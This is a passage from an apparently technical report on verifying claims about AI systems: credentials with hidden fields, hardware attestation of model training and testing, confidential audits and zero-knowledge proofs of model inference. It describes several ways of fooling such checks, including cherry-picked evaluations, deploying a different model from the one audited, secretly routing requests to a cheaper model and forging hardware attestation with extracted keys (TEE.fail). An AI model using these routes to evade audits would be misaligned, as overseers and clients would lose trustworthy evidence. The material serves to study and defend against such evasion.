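Each level of the tree has half as many hashes as the one below it, so the company needs to send only one extra hash per level. A million payments need 20 levels, because 2²⁰ = 1,048,576, and 20 hashes take up 640 bytes. A billion payments would need 30 levels.

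One payment chosen by the company is poor evidence that it always obtains approval. The client would get better evidence by choosing 60 large payments at random after the bank has signed the root, and counting any payment the company won't open as a violation. The client needs to know which entries are large payments, so the bank could keep those in a separate log. As with the accountant's sample, a company that skipped approval for 5% of them would have about a one-in-twenty chance of going undetected. The 60 proofs would total less than 40 kilobytes, and the client would see none of the other payments.

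### Showings that cannot be linked

A salted-hash credential includes the same signature and list of hashes whichever fields the holder reveals. Two verifiers who compare what they received can therefore tell that they have seen the same credential, even if the holder revealed no fields to either. This hardly matters to a company that shows a certificate under its own name, but someone who proves her age to a dating site and a gambling site may not want them to find out that they share a customer.

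One remedy is for the issuer to supply a batch of credentials with the same facts but different salts, keys and signatures, so that the holder can use a new one each time. Fett and colleagues say this can prevent verifiers from linking a holder's visits, provided that the issuer also rounds or randomises dates. Batches do not help if a verifier passes the credential to the issuer, which can recognise its own signature. Fett and colleagues consider this problem impossible to solve with salted hashes.

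BBS signatures, named after the cryptographers Boneh, Boyen and Shacham, solve this problem because the holder never shows the signature. The issuer signs all the fields together, and the signature stays the same size regardless of the number of fields. Each time the holder presents the credential, it derives a new zero-knowledge proof that it has a valid signature on a list of fields that includes the revealed ones.

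The mathematics uses points on an elliptic curve. Anyone can add two points or multiply a point by a number, but nobody knows a practical way to undo the multiplication. In simplified form, the assessor turns the five fields into numbers *m*₁ to *m*₅ and combines them with fixed public points:

*B* = *P* + *m*₁*H*₁ + … + *m*₅*H*₅.

The assessor has a secret number *x*. It picks a random number *e* and computes the point *A* for which (*x* + *e*)*A* = *B*. The signature is the pair (*A*, *e*), and only someone who knows *x* can produce it.

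To show the certificate, the company picks a new random number *r* and sends the client two points:

*A*′ = *rA* and *B*′ = *r*(*B* − *eA*).

Since *B* − *eA* = *xA*, the second point is *x* times the first. The client can check this with the assessor's public key, without learning *x* or *A*. The company also proves in zero knowledge that it made the points from a *B* that contains the two revealed values in the right places. Because *r* is random, *A*′ is equally likely to be any nonzero point in the curve subgroup being used, so even an assessor that kept every *A* could not tell which one the company used.

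Looker, Kalos and colleagues (2025) explain in *The BBS Signature Scheme*, a draft internet specification, that proofs stay unlinkable even if the issuer and several verifiers pool their data. With commonly used sizes, a proof takes 272 bytes plus 32 for each hidden field, or 368 bytes for the certificate above. But other information in a showing can still identify the holder. If the holder reveals a tax number twice, verifiers can link the two showings. The issuer can also attach a header that the holder must always reveal, and a header unique to one person would identify her every time.

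A powerful enough quantum computer could forge BBS signatures but, according to Looker and colleagues, could not uncover the fields a holder had hidden in earlier proofs.

### Proving that a hidden number is small enough

Sometimes the verifier needs to know only whether a number is above or below a threshold. With salted hashes, the issuer has to anticipate the threshold and sign the answer in advance, such as "over 18". With a range proof, the holder can prove that the number is above or below a threshold the issuer didn't anticipate.

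*BBS and Modular Sub-proofs with JSON Web Proofs* (Bormann, 2026) describes a credential format in which the holder can reveal a field, hide it or commit to it. The commitment has the form *C* = *mG* + *sH*, where *m* is the hidden number, *s* is random, and *G* and *H* are public points. Unlike hashes, these commitments can be added together to give a commitment to the sum of the hidden numbers.

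Suppose an insurer will cover the purchasing agent only if it paid fewer than 8 of the 200 fake invoices. The company's number is 4, which it does not want to reveal. It writes the number in binary, as 1 × 4 + 0 × 2 + 0 × 1, and makes a commitment to each digit: *D*₂, *D*₁ and *D*₀. It then proves that each hidden digit *b* satisfies *b*² = *b*, which is true only of 0 and 1. It also chooses the random parts so that

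4*D*₂ + 2*D*₁ + *D*₀ = *C*.

The insurer checks this equation. Three binary digits can represent at most 7, so the hidden number must be below 8. The BBS proof shows that *C* contains the number the assessor signed. Without that link, the company could have committed to any small number.

An insurer that is allowed to keep asking questions can still find the exact number. If each answer halves the remaining possibilities, eight questions are enough for a whole number between 0 and 200. To prevent this, the company would have to limit the number of questions or agree on one threshold in advance.

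In Bormann's example, a woman reveals her surname and proves that her credential hasn't expired without showing the expiry date, which might help to identify her. The format is an early draft, and some parts are still missing.

### The EU wallet and mobile driving licences

The largest planned use of these tools is the EU Digital Identity Wallet, a phone app that will hold identity cards, driving licences, education records and other documents. Every member state must offer one within 24 months of 24 December 2024, when the first detailed rules took effect, according to RIA's *Digital wallet, or the European Union Digital Identity application (EUDI Wallet)*. Residents don't have to use it.

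Most EU countries will miss the deadline for delivering a digital identity wallet. Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported that three of the 27 countries had delivered one by mid-September. Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026), published on 2 December, quotes a Latvian official as saying that practically no country will meet the deadline. The official may be counting only certified wallets, since the European Commission is still working on the certification requirements. The EU's cybersecurity agency, quoted in Biometric Update's *EU Commission doubtful all member states will be able launch EUDI wallets*, said that no wallet had been deployed or certified in early 2026.

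Mobile driving licences, which several US states already issue, follow the international standard ISO/IEC 18013-5. Like SD-JWT, they use salted hashes, and Fett and colleagues point out that they have the same linkability problem.

Cryptographers object that the EU wallet's design does not meet the EU's own law. Under that law, the wallet framework must not let issuers obtain data for tracking users and must enable techniques that ensure unlinkability. Flamini, Lehmann and Zacharakis (2026), in *Anonymous Credentials for the EUDI Wallet*, explain that the wallet relies on ordinary signatures, which act as unique identifiers. Issuing credentials in batches is resource-intensive and does not prevent tracking if the issuer and verifier cooperate. Slides on the website of IACR, an association of cryptologists, also describe the current solution as falling short of the legal requirement. Digital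 rights groups warn that the wallet could make people easier to track, according to Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026).

The technical part of the objection is hard to dispute, because the SD-JWT standard itself describes the same weakness. How much the weakness matters depends on the use. Someone who opens a bank account has to identify herself anyway, so unlinkability would give her little. Flamini and colleagues accept this and suggest starting with online age checks, where the website doesn't need to know who the visitor is.

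They also explain why the wallet doesn't yet use anonymous credentials, the general name for credentials with unlinkable showings. National identity cards may use only cryptography from an approved list, which does not include zero-knowledge proofs. In addition, a credential that nobody can trace is easy to share, so a teenager could borrow an adult's proof of age without anyone noticing. The usual defence is to tie the credential to a key locked inside the phone's secure chip. But these chips support only an older signature method, ECDSA, which was not designed for zero-knowledge proofs. Flamini and colleagues give rough estimates of what the possible combinations would cost:

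| Issuer's signature | Phone's signature | Time | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBS | A newer type that suits such proofs | 10 ms | 1 kB |
| BBS | ECDSA | 350 ms | 1.5 to 125 kB, depending on the method |
| ECDSA | ECDSA | 400 ms | 300 kB |

If these estimates hold, today's phones could produce unlinkable proofs in less than half a second, and the last option would require no changes from issuers. The remaining work is mainly standardisation and approval. However, the estimates come from researchers who design such systems. In *So Many Anonymous Credentials, So Little Adoption*, Moro argues that adoption is delayed because new methods have to fit existing technology, organisations and institutions that are slow to change, and not simply because of obstruction or indifference to privacy.

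Even an anonymous credential normally reveals who issued it, so a proof of age signed by Estonia suggests that the holder is Estonian. Flamini and colleagues describe methods for proving that the issuer is on a list without revealing which one it is. For a list of 64 issuers, the proof is smaller than 5 kilobytes.

### Expiry and revocation

A signature stays valid after the facts have changed. If the assessor signs a certificate in January and discovers in March that the purchasing agent can bypass the approval rule, the certificate will still pass every cryptographic check. The client therefore has to check whether the certificate has expired or the assessor has revoked it.

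Fett and colleagues forbid issuers from letting holders hide a credential's expiry date. Because a careless issuer might allow this anyway, they also require the verifier to reject a credential if a date the verifier needs is missing.

Revocation is harder to check privately. If the client asks the assessor about one certificate, the assessor learns who is dealing with the company. To avoid this, the assessor can publish a status list with one bit for each certificate, 0 for valid and 1 for revoked. The client downloads the whole list and looks up the company's position in it. A list for a million certificates takes only 125 kilobytes. The assessor can still see when someone downloads the list, but not which certificate they are checking. However, a fixed position in the list is a unique identifier, so a BBS credential would lose its unlinkability unless the holder could prove its status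 without revealing the position.

The assessor could instead issue certificates that last a week and stop renewing them if it finds a fault. The client would then need no status list, but the company could keep showing a bad certificate for up to seven days.

### Who decides what stays hidden

These credentials let the holder withhold facts, but others can still demand them. A client could insist on seeing all five fields before it signs a contract, and the company might have to agree. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch #3/2025* (2025) treats over-disclosure as one of the risks of identity wallets. A bar that needs to know only that a customer is over 18 can still ask for her name and address, and many customers will tap "agree". Cryptography can let the bar check her age without seeing the rest, but the bar will limit its request only if a law, a contract or competition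 makes it do so.

The opposite problem is cherry-picking. A signature shows only who made a statement, not whether it is true. In the example, every check succeeded even though the company hid the four fake invoices.

The assessor can prevent this because, as the issuer, it decides which fields the company may hide. It could put the number of fake invoices in the part of the credential that is always visible, or combine all the test results into one field that the company must show in full or not at all. But the company pays the assessor and may ask it not to, so the client should say which fields it requires before the assessment starts.

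The format also affects whether a client can notice that a field is being withheld. SD-JWT conceals the names of hidden fields, so the client may not know that anyone counted fake invoices. Bormann's format shows every verifier the full list of field names, which is the same for all certificates of one type. If the assessor has no value for a field, it inserts a standard decoy, which the holder can reveal. A company whose agent had never faced the fake-invoice test could therefore prove that the assessor had left the field empty, so a company that refused to reveal the field could no longer pass for one with nothing to disclose.

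## Statements signed by hardware: from measured code to attested properties

An assessor's certificate can show that version 3 of the purchasing agent passed its tests, but not that the company's server is running version 3 today. Hardware attestation can show which version is running. A chip in the server signs a statement identifying the code the server is running, and the client checks whether it matches the version the assessor examined.

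### How a chip reports what a server is running

The older design uses a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip in many computers. Poritz, Schunter and colleagues (2004), in *Property Attestation*, describe the procedure:

1. When the server starts, a short program that everyone has to trust hashes the next program before running it. That program hashes the one after it, and so on up to the operating system and, if the system supports it, the applications.
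2. Each hash goes into a register inside the chip. Software can't overwrite the register but only add to it, and the chip then computes: new value = H(old value ‖ hash of the next program).
3. The client sends the server a fresh random number, called a challenge.
4. The chip signs the register's value together with the challenge, using a key that it protects.
5. The server sends the client this signature and a log of the programs it has loaded. The client repeats the hashing from the log and checks that it arrives at the signed value. It then compares each program's hash with a reference value, which is the hash of a version it accepts.

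Each program's hash is recorded by the preceding program before it starts, so a malicious program can't remove its trace, although the chip does not stop it from running. The log needs no protection, because a false entry would lead to a different final value. The challenge prevents the company from reusing an old signature.

The reference value has to come from someone who knows what the program does. The assessor could compile the source code it has examined, publish the hash of the resulting file and require the company to run exactly that file. This would avoid the problem in Banbury, where inspectors had the source code but could not match it to the binaries in the phone networks.

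### Enclaves

A TPM's log can cover everything from the start-up code to the applications, so the client has to assess the whole machine. An enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, reduces this work. It is a part of a computer that the processor isolates from the rest, including software controlled by the machine's owner. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory, and the signed statement covers the code loaded inside it and the components that enforce the isolation.

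Intel's SGX isolates part of a single program. Intel's newer TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP isolate a whole virtual machine, meaning an operating system and its programs running on hardware shared with others. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that this separates three roles: a cloud provider runs the chip, a manufacturer such as Intel secures it, and the customer controls the data.

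Code inside an enclave can also add a short piece of data to the signed statement. Suppose the purchasing company runs its approval module in an enclave. The module creates a signing key there and adds the matching public key to the statement. If the company's bank accepts only payment orders signed with that key, the agent can't pay from the account without going through the module. The client would still need the assessor to confirm that the module works, and the bank to confirm that no company card draws on the same account.

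### Three faults in comparing hashes

In 2004, Poritz and colleagues argued that comparing hashes was a poor way to decide whether to trust a computer. Sadeghi and Stüble made the same argument that year in *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms*.

The first fault is that the statement reveals the machine's exact software configuration. A client who checks the log learns the name and version of every program on the server. Sadeghi and Stüble point out that this makes attacks easier, because an attacker no longer has to probe the machine to find out what it runs.

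Second, every update makes the list of good hashes out of date. If a server loads ten programs, each with five acceptable versions, there are 5¹⁰, or almost ten million, acceptable configurations. With the log, the client can check the programs one at a time, but it still needs 50 reference values and another for every patch. Poritz and colleagues accept that this is practical within a firm whose machines are nearly identical.

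Updates cause another problem because a TPM can lock data to a configuration and release it only when the register holds the right value. If the purchasing company locked its bank key this way, its next security patch could lock the company out of its own account.

Finally, a known hash identifies a program but doesn't prove that the program is free of flaws. A verifier who can't analyse every program is likely to accept only a few well-known ones. Sadeghi and Stüble feared that a seller of films or music might refuse to deal with computers running Linux, even if they were as secure as those running the dominant operating system. Large vendors could then use attestation to keep rivals out of the market.

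### A trusted party that turns configurations into properties

Both papers proposed that the verifier should learn whether a machine has a required property, and not which software gives it that property. Sadeghi and Stüble first imagine an ideal chip that works this out for itself, but consider it difficult, if not impossible, to build. They therefore bring in a trusted third party, which examines a configuration *S* and signs a certificate that *S* has property *P*. The property holds for a particular server if all of these checks succeed:

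- The chip has signed the server's current configuration *S*′ and the fresh challenge.
- The third party has signed the certificate linking *S* and *P*.
- *S*′ is the same as *S*.
- *P* is the property the verifier asked for.

A client that ran these checks itself would still see the configuration. Poritz and colleagues put a separate machine, the verification proxy, between the client and the company's server. The client sends the proxy a challenge and a list of the certifiers it trusts. The proxy obtains the signed measurements and the log from the server, looks up the certificates and sends the client a signed list of properties. Sadeghi and Stüble also suggest a zero-knowledge proof that a matching certificate exists, which would remove the need for a proxy.

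The company has to trust the proxy to keep the configuration secret, and the client has to trust it to report the properties correctly. Both can check the proxy by ordinary hash comparison, which works well here because proxies would run only a few standard programs. The proxy could run in an isolated compartment of the company's own server.

This design combines the two professions' meanings of "attestation". The third party acts as a certification body, and Sadeghi and Stüble suggest that it could evaluate configurations much as Common Criteria assessors evaluate products. The chip then shows that the system is running the certified configuration.

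The company still needs a new certificate after each update, but the client can keep asking for the same property. The drawback is that the client can't see which modules the server runs, so if researchers find a flaw in module 2.1, the client has to rely on the third party to revoke the certificate. Certificates that expire quickly would limit the damage, though Sadeghi and Stüble call this solution simple but unsatisfying.

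### Doing without the trusted party

*Property-Based Attestation without a Trusted Third Party* (Chen, Löhr and colleagues, 2008) describes a variant for two parties who can agree on a list of acceptable configurations, *m*₁ to *m*ₙ. The server then proves that its own configuration *m* is on the list without revealing which one it is.

The chip signs a commitment to *m*. In the notation used above for range proofs, this is

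*C* = *mG* + *sH*,

where *s* is random. The chip gives *s* to the server's software, which subtracts each configuration on the list from the commitment:

*Y*ⱼ = *C* − *m*ⱼ*G*.

When *m*ⱼ is the server's own configuration, the two terms in *G* cancel and leave *Y*ⱼ = *sH*, so the software knows the secret multiplier *s*. It can't work out the multiplier for any other entry because it doesn't know how *G* relates to *H*. It then produces a ring signature, which proves that the signer knows the multiplier for one of the points *Y*₁ to *Y*ₙ without revealing which one. If *m* were not on the list, the software would know none of the multipliers and could not sign.

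A short list gives little secrecy, since a client can guess the server's configuration correctly half the time if there are only two entries. Repeated queries can also reveal the configuration. If the server passes once with the list A, B, C and again with the list C, D, E, it must be running C. Chen and colleagues therefore want the server to refuse short lists and guard against repeated queries. With their suggested sizes, the ring signature takes 20 bytes per configuration plus 20 more, or about 20 kilobytes for a list of 1,000. The TPMs of the time would have needed new firmware, because they had no command for signing a commitment to a configuration.

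The variant suits two firms that both know the software on the list, but not the purchasing company's client, who has never seen the prompts and can't say which versions are acceptable. Chen and colleagues accept that some users will still have to rely on others to judge the configurations, but each side can then choose its own adviser.

### Attesting how a model was trained and tested

Hardware can also sign facts about a machine-learning model. Laminator, the 2024 proposal for hardware-signed model cards, runs the training or testing program inside an SGX enclave. The program hashes its inputs and outputs and adds the hashes to the signed statement. But the whole computation has to fit in the enclave and run on an ordinary processor, which is too slow for large language models.

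Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, extend the method to such models. PAL\*M runs in a protected virtual machine and can use a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that does most of the computation for large models. For each operation, it hashes the items that the claim is about:

| Operation | What PAL\*M hashes | What the verifier learns |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset statistics | The dataset and the resulting figures | These figures describe this dataset |
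| Training | The data, model design, settings and finished model | This training produced this model |
| Fine-tuning (further training) | The original model, settings, new data and resulting model | This model came from that one |
| Evaluation | The model, test data and score | The model got this score on this test |
| Chat | The model, question, earlier conversation and answer | This model gave this answer |

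(Where a model is involved, PAL\*M also hashes its tokenizer, which splits text into pieces the model can process.)

A verifier can join these statements into a chain. If the model produced by fine-tuning has the same hash as the model in the evaluation, the score belongs to the fine-tuned model. The company doesn't have to reveal the model or the data. However, the verifier needs a trusted source for the hashes, because a hash alone doesn't show which test it belongs to. The verifier also has to check the hash of PAL\*M, since a different program could report false measurements.

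PAL\*M does not prevent cherry-picking by itself. The purchasing company could still run an evaluation 20 times and show only the best result. For single answers, Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest that the verifier publish challenges that expire, which leaves less time for repeated attempts. The verifier can also require a statement about a whole chat session, so it can check the earlier questions and answers.

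### Hashing data that arrive in random order

A dataset for training a language model is often too big for the protected memory, so it stays on an ordinary disk, and the training program reads records from it in random order. If PAL\*M hashed the whole file in advance, the machine's owner could change a record before the program read it. PAL\*M therefore hashes each record as the program reads it.

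An ordinary running hash, like the one in a TPM's register, would give a different result for each order. PAL\*M instead turns each record's hash into a number and multiplies the numbers together:

MSH = *h*(*d*₁ ‖ 1) × *h*(*d*₂ ‖ 2) × … × *h*(*d*ₙ ‖ *n*) mod *q*.

Here *d*₁ is the first record in the dataset, and "mod *q*" means the remainder after dividing by a large prime number *q*. Suppose that *q* is 11 and three records have the hashes 3, 5 and 7. Their product is 105 in whatever order the program reads them, and the remainder is 6. If the owner replaces the second record with one whose hash is 4, the product is 84 and the remainder is 7. With a prime as small as 11, a cheat could easily find a replacement that gives the original remainder, so PAL\*M uses a prime with 2,048 bits.

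Each hash includes the record's position so that reordering can be detected. Without it, the owner could supply record 900 when the program requests record 1, then supply record 1 later. The product would stay the same, but the owner would have chosen the order of training, which can affect how fairly the finished model treats different groups. With the position included, *h*(*d*₉₀₀ ‖ 1) is not one of the expected factors, so the product changes.

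The method works only if the program reads every record exactly once. For partial reads, Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest a Merkle tree. PAL\*M can also sign a statement that an ordinary hash and a product hash come from the same dataset, which is useful if an assessor has published only the ordinary hash.

### Evidence from two chips, and what it costs

PAL\*M's prototype uses an Intel processor with TDX and an Nvidia H100 GPU. The GPU signs a statement about its firmware and settings, and PAL\*M includes this statement in its measurements. An encrypted connection, set up when the virtual machine starts, ties the machine to that GPU. If the company attached an ordinary GPU instead, the signed statement would be missing. The verifier gets reference values for the two chips from Intel and Nvidia.

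Chantasantitam and colleagues put PAL\*M's overhead at less than 11% for common operations, although their detailed results go slightly higher. These are some of the results with the data on disk:

| Operation | Time without PAL\*M | Time with PAL\*M | Overhead as a share of total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B | 258 min | 262 min | 1.4% |
| Training GPT-2, a small language model | 401 min | 425 min | 5.6% |
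| Testing Llama-3.1-8B on general knowledge | 7.8 min | 8.8 min | 11.2% |
| Chat session of 50 prompts with Llama-3.1-8B | 227 s | 256 s | 11.4% |
| Computing statistics for a dataset | 332 min | 577 min | 42.5% |
| One prompt to Llama-3.1-8B | 14.5 s | 43.3 s | 66.4% |

The percentages are shares of the longer time, so an overhead of 66% means that the prompt took about three times as long. Hashing a record takes about 2.5 milliseconds whatever the program does with it. That adds little to fine-tuning, which takes hundreds of milliseconds per record, but a lot to simple statistics. For a single prompt, most of the extra time goes into hashing the model, which PAL\*M does only once per session. The purchasing company could therefore reduce the overhead per request by covering many requests with one statement. The baseline times were also measured in a protected virtual machine, so the percentages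 don't show how much slower that is than an ordinary one.

Chantasantitam and colleagues also checked the protocol with Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on a mathematical model of a protocol. The check confirmed that a dishonest owner could not forge or replay a statement undetected, assuming the chips keep their keys secret. The paper does not cover physical attacks on the chips.

### Attestable Audits: a secret test of a secret model

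An auditor may want to keep its test secret from the developer, who could otherwise train the model to pass it. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use an enclave as a meeting place for two parties who won't show each other their files. Their protocol has three steps:

1. *Preparation.* This step is optional. The developer checks the enclave's signed statement, which contains a public key, and uses the key to send its model in encrypted form. The enclave compresses the model by storing its numbers less precisely, and signs the hashes of the original and compressed versions.
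2. *Audit.* The developer sends the model and the auditor sends the test, both encrypted, to a fresh enclave. It runs the test and signs a statement linking the hashes of the model and the test to the score. The statement goes into a public log.
3. *Use.* The developer loads the model into another enclave, which checks that its hash matches the one in the log. A user sends an encrypted prompt and receives the answer with a signed statement linking it to the audited model and its score.

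The user learns the score but can't see the test, so someone has to vouch that the test was demanding. Schnabl and colleagues have the auditor agree on the test with a regulator beforehand. The log could also expose cherry-picking. The enclave publishes one statement when it starts and another with the result, so if both went into the log, a start without a result would show that somebody had abandoned an audit.

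The prototype ran a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B in an enclave on Amazon's cloud, with 500 prompts from each of three standard tests. The enclave could not use a GPU, which made the audit slow and expensive:

| Set-up | Tokens (pieces of text) per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPU, no enclave | 202 | $0.12 |
| Ordinary processor, no enclave | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| Ordinary processor, enclave | 1.84 | $5.80 |

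The ordinary processor without an enclave cost about 22 times as much per token as the GPU. The enclave cost about 2.2 times as much as the ordinary processor, and so about 48 times as much as the GPU (5.80 / 0.12). The paper's introduction and conclusion give the enclave's cost as 21.7 times the GPU's, but that is the ratio for the ordinary processor.

Little of this overhead comes from the isolation. The enclave was only 10% slower than the same number of processor cores without an enclave, but it needed a machine that cost twice as much per hour, because the host system also needs cores. Schnabl and colleagues expect that GPUs with enclave support could reduce the overhead to about five times.

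Compression affects what the audit proves. The compressed model answered 51.4% of general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on the GPU. If a developer audits the compressed model but deploys the full one, users get a system that behaves differently from the one tested. The signed link between the two hashes shows that one model came from the other, but someone still has to judge whether the compressed model's score applies to the full model.

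### TEE.fail: forged statements from a genuine chip

All these guarantees depend on the chip's signing key staying secret. In *TEE.fail*, an attack disclosed in October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues extracted this key by placing a device between a server's processor and its memory and recording the data that passed between them. The processor encrypts these data, but the encryption leaked enough information for the researchers to recover the key. Their equipment cost less than $1,000, with parts available second-hand, whereas an earlier estimate had put the cost at about $170,000.

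The Intel server in the experiment had all its security updates and counted as fully trusted. The researchers could use its key to sign any statement about software running without protection. They also passed off a statement from an Nvidia GPU in another computer as their own, and extracted signing keys from a protected virtual machine on AMD's newest server chips.

The manufacturers replied that they had never promised protection against someone with physical access. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says that such attacks remain outside the scope of the company's guarantees, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that AMD does not plan to provide mitigations. According to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*, both companies had responded the same way to two similar attacks on older memory.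 Chuang and colleagues report that Intel can't fix the encryption in existing processors with an update.

This reply is reasonable for a customer who fears hackers but trusts the cloud provider's building and staff. It is much less reassuring for a regulator or client, because the prover is then the party that might cheat. If the purchasing company owns its servers, it has the physical access it needs to forge a statement that module 2.1 is running, and it could then let the agent make any payment.

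The attack also weakens Attestable Audits, which appeared a few months earlier. Schnabl and colleagues list physical attackers among those their design resists, partly because the chip encrypts its memory. Chuang and colleagues attacked Intel and AMD chips, not Amazon's system, but the design is meant to work on those chips too. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running an audit separately on several manufacturers' hardware. A verifier who required matching statements from two manufacturers' hardware could be deceived only if both failed, but the model would leak if either failed.

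### Proving where the chip is

Since the attack needs physical access, later proposals try to show that the chip is in a data centre whose operator has no reason to attack it. *Mind the Gap* (Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, 2026) explains that an ordinary statement certifies what code is running but not where, and compares two ways to add the location.

With Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement, a cloud provider signs a certificate for the identity number of each machine it owns. The processor includes this number in its statements, and the verifier checks that it matches the certificate. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Mahhouk and colleagues, 2025) proposes the other method, Data Center Execution Assurance, which links the processor's statement to one from a TPM that the data centre's operator vouches for, so that both must come from the same physical machine. This method can also check the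 host's software, but is harder to install. Two employees of Flashbots, the company behind the second method, wrote the comparison, though they conclude that Intel's simpler method may be enough for ordinary cloud customers.

Neither method removes the need to trust the operator. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach point out that a dishonest operator could take a certified machine out of the building, and the machine would keep producing valid statements until the certificate expired or the operator updated its records. The methods could help the purchasing company's client if the company rents its servers from a large cloud provider that has little to gain from helping it cheat. They would not help if the company runs its own data centre, because the company would be vouching for its own machine.

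An attacker can also break secrecy without physical access. Intel's *TDXRay* (April 2026) responds to research claiming that a malicious cloud host can infer sensitive data from protected virtual machines by watching how they use shared parts of the processor. Intel says programmers can prevent this by following its guidance on writing the software that runs inside these machines. The purchasing company would have to follow that guidance to keep its haggling prices from a dishonest host.

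### Tampering after the measurement

Even if a chip's key is secure, its signed measurement can be misleading, because the chip measures code when the code is loaded. An attacker who later exploits a flaw in the running program may change it in memory without changing the signed hash. Sadeghi and Stüble already listed the assumption that code stays unchanged after loading among those that ordinary operating systems could not satisfy.

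*Towards Auditable Properties of Machine Learning Systems* (Chantasantitam, 2026), a University of Waterloo master's thesis, applies the point to AI models. After the measurement, an attacker could load a malicious version of a model or alter its weights in memory. A service might also send a customer's request to a smaller, cheaper model than the one it advertises. The thesis proposes EVOLVE, a system that monitors the program as it runs.

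*Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) explains how EVOLVE works. Before deployment, a tool rewrites the program so that every instruction that changes memory must go through a monitor, except those that change only a function's temporary variables, which are stored separately. The monitor also checks jumps whose destinations are computed while the program runs, because an attacker could redirect them.

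When a request arrives, the monitor sets a marker to 1. If code that doesn't belong to the requested model tries to change the answer, the monitor sets the marker to 0. At the end, the hardware signs a statement covering the request, the answer and the marker. The monitor is part of the virtual machine's start-up software, so its own hash is in the statement too, and the program it watches can't change the marker.

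In tests on an Intel server, requests took 1.07 times as long on average for decision trees, a simple kind of model, and 2.13 times as long for small neural networks. The tests did not include large language models. EVOLVE relies on the same signing keys as other hardware attestation, so a company that extracted one could sign a false marker.

For the purchasing agent, such a monitor could show that the approval module produced a decision to release 2,000 euros and that no other code altered it before output. It would not show that the decision was right. If the module accepted a forged approval because of a programming error, the marker would still be 1.

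## Zero-knowledge proofs about a hidden model

A chip's signed statement is weak evidence about the purchasing agent if the company owns the server and can extract the chip's key. A zero-knowledge proof doesn't depend on such a key. The company runs a program that turns a computation into a proof, and the client checks the proof on its own computer without seeing the model. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes how a customer could use such proofs to detect a routing service that secretly substitutes another model to save money.

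Proofs could also replace some of an auditor's work. According to a research summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, companies are unwilling to open their models and data even to auditors.

### Completeness, soundness and zero knowledge

A proof concerns a statement that both sides know and a secret, called the witness, that makes the statement true. Suppose the company has published a commitment *c* to its model's weights. The statement could be "the model behind *c* answers 'hold for approval' to this request". The witness would be the weights and the random number used to create the commitment.

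Auditors of machine-learning models normally need proofs with three properties, according to Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*:

- *Completeness:* if the statement is true and both sides follow the procedure, the verifier accepts.
- *Soundness:* if the statement is false, a cheating prover has only a tiny chance of getting the verifier to accept.
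- *Zero knowledge:* the verifier learns nothing except that the statement is true.

Proofs about committed models need knowledge soundness, a stronger kind of soundness in which a prover who convinces the verifier must have the witness. The client needs to know that the company has a model that matches *c* and gives the desired answer, not just that one exists. There are far more possible files than hashes, so such a model almost certainly exists, even if nobody could ever find it.

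A proof is zero-knowledge if a program that doesn't know the witness can produce messages that nobody can tell apart from a real proof. The verifier could have run this program itself, so it learns nothing from the prover's messages. In the same way, the warhead inspector knew before each measurement that a genuine warhead would give 1,000 bubbles. A cheating prover can't use the program, because it works only if it can choose the verifier's random challenges in advance.

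### From the weights to a proof

The procedure has four steps. First, the company converts the weights to whole numbers and publishes a commitment to them. Unlike a plain hash, this commitment lets the company later reveal a single value and prove that it was computed from the committed weights.

Second, the company writes the model's computation as equations. A language model mostly multiplies large tables of numbers, and each entry in the result is a sum of products. Other steps, such as exponentials, are hard to express this way. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains that provers handle them with a fixed list of valid input-output pairs, and prove that every pair they used is on the list.

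The equations hold modulo a large prime, so a cheating company could change the model's answer by using sums that are wrong in ordinary arithmetic. Modulo 11, for example, 6 + 7 = 2 is correct. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a proof system that uses a prime of about 2.1 billion and limits the size of every intermediate number, so that no sum can wrap around.

Third, the company produces the proof. Many systems use a method called sumcheck, which lets the client check a long sum without adding it up. Suppose the model has two weights, 3 and 5, and the client's inputs are 4 and 2. The company claims that the output is 3 × 4 + 5 × 2 = 22. Both sides extend each pair of numbers to a straight line:

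*w*(*t*) = 3 + 2*t*, which gives the weights at *t* = 0 and *t* = 1;

*a*(*t*) = 4 − 2*t*, which gives the inputs at the same points.

The company sends the product of the two lines, *g*(*t*) = 12 + 2*t* − 4*t*². The client checks that *g*(0) + *g*(1) = 12 + 10 = 22.

Fourth, the client checks *g* against the commitment at a random point, say *t* = 7. The company reveals *w*(7) = 17 and proves that this value fits the commitment. The client computes *a*(7) = −10 from its own inputs. The product is −170, which equals *g*(7), so the client accepts.

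If the company claims 23 instead, it has to send a different formula, such as 12 + 3*t* − 4*t*², which gives the required 12 + 11 = 23. But at *t* = 7 this formula gives −163 instead of −170, so the client rejects the proof. Two different quadratic formulas agree at no more than two points, so a false claim will almost certainly fail if the company doesn't know the client's choice in advance. Solberg's system chooses from about 2¹²⁴ points. For longer sums, the two sides repeat the procedure, and each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of a million products takes 20 rounds. Solberg puts the soundness error of the whole system at 2⁻¹⁰³, or about one in 10³¹.

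The client doesn't have to be online to send its challenges, because the company can compute each one as a hash of everything it has sent so far. The company can't control the hash's output. The result is a file that anyone can check later.

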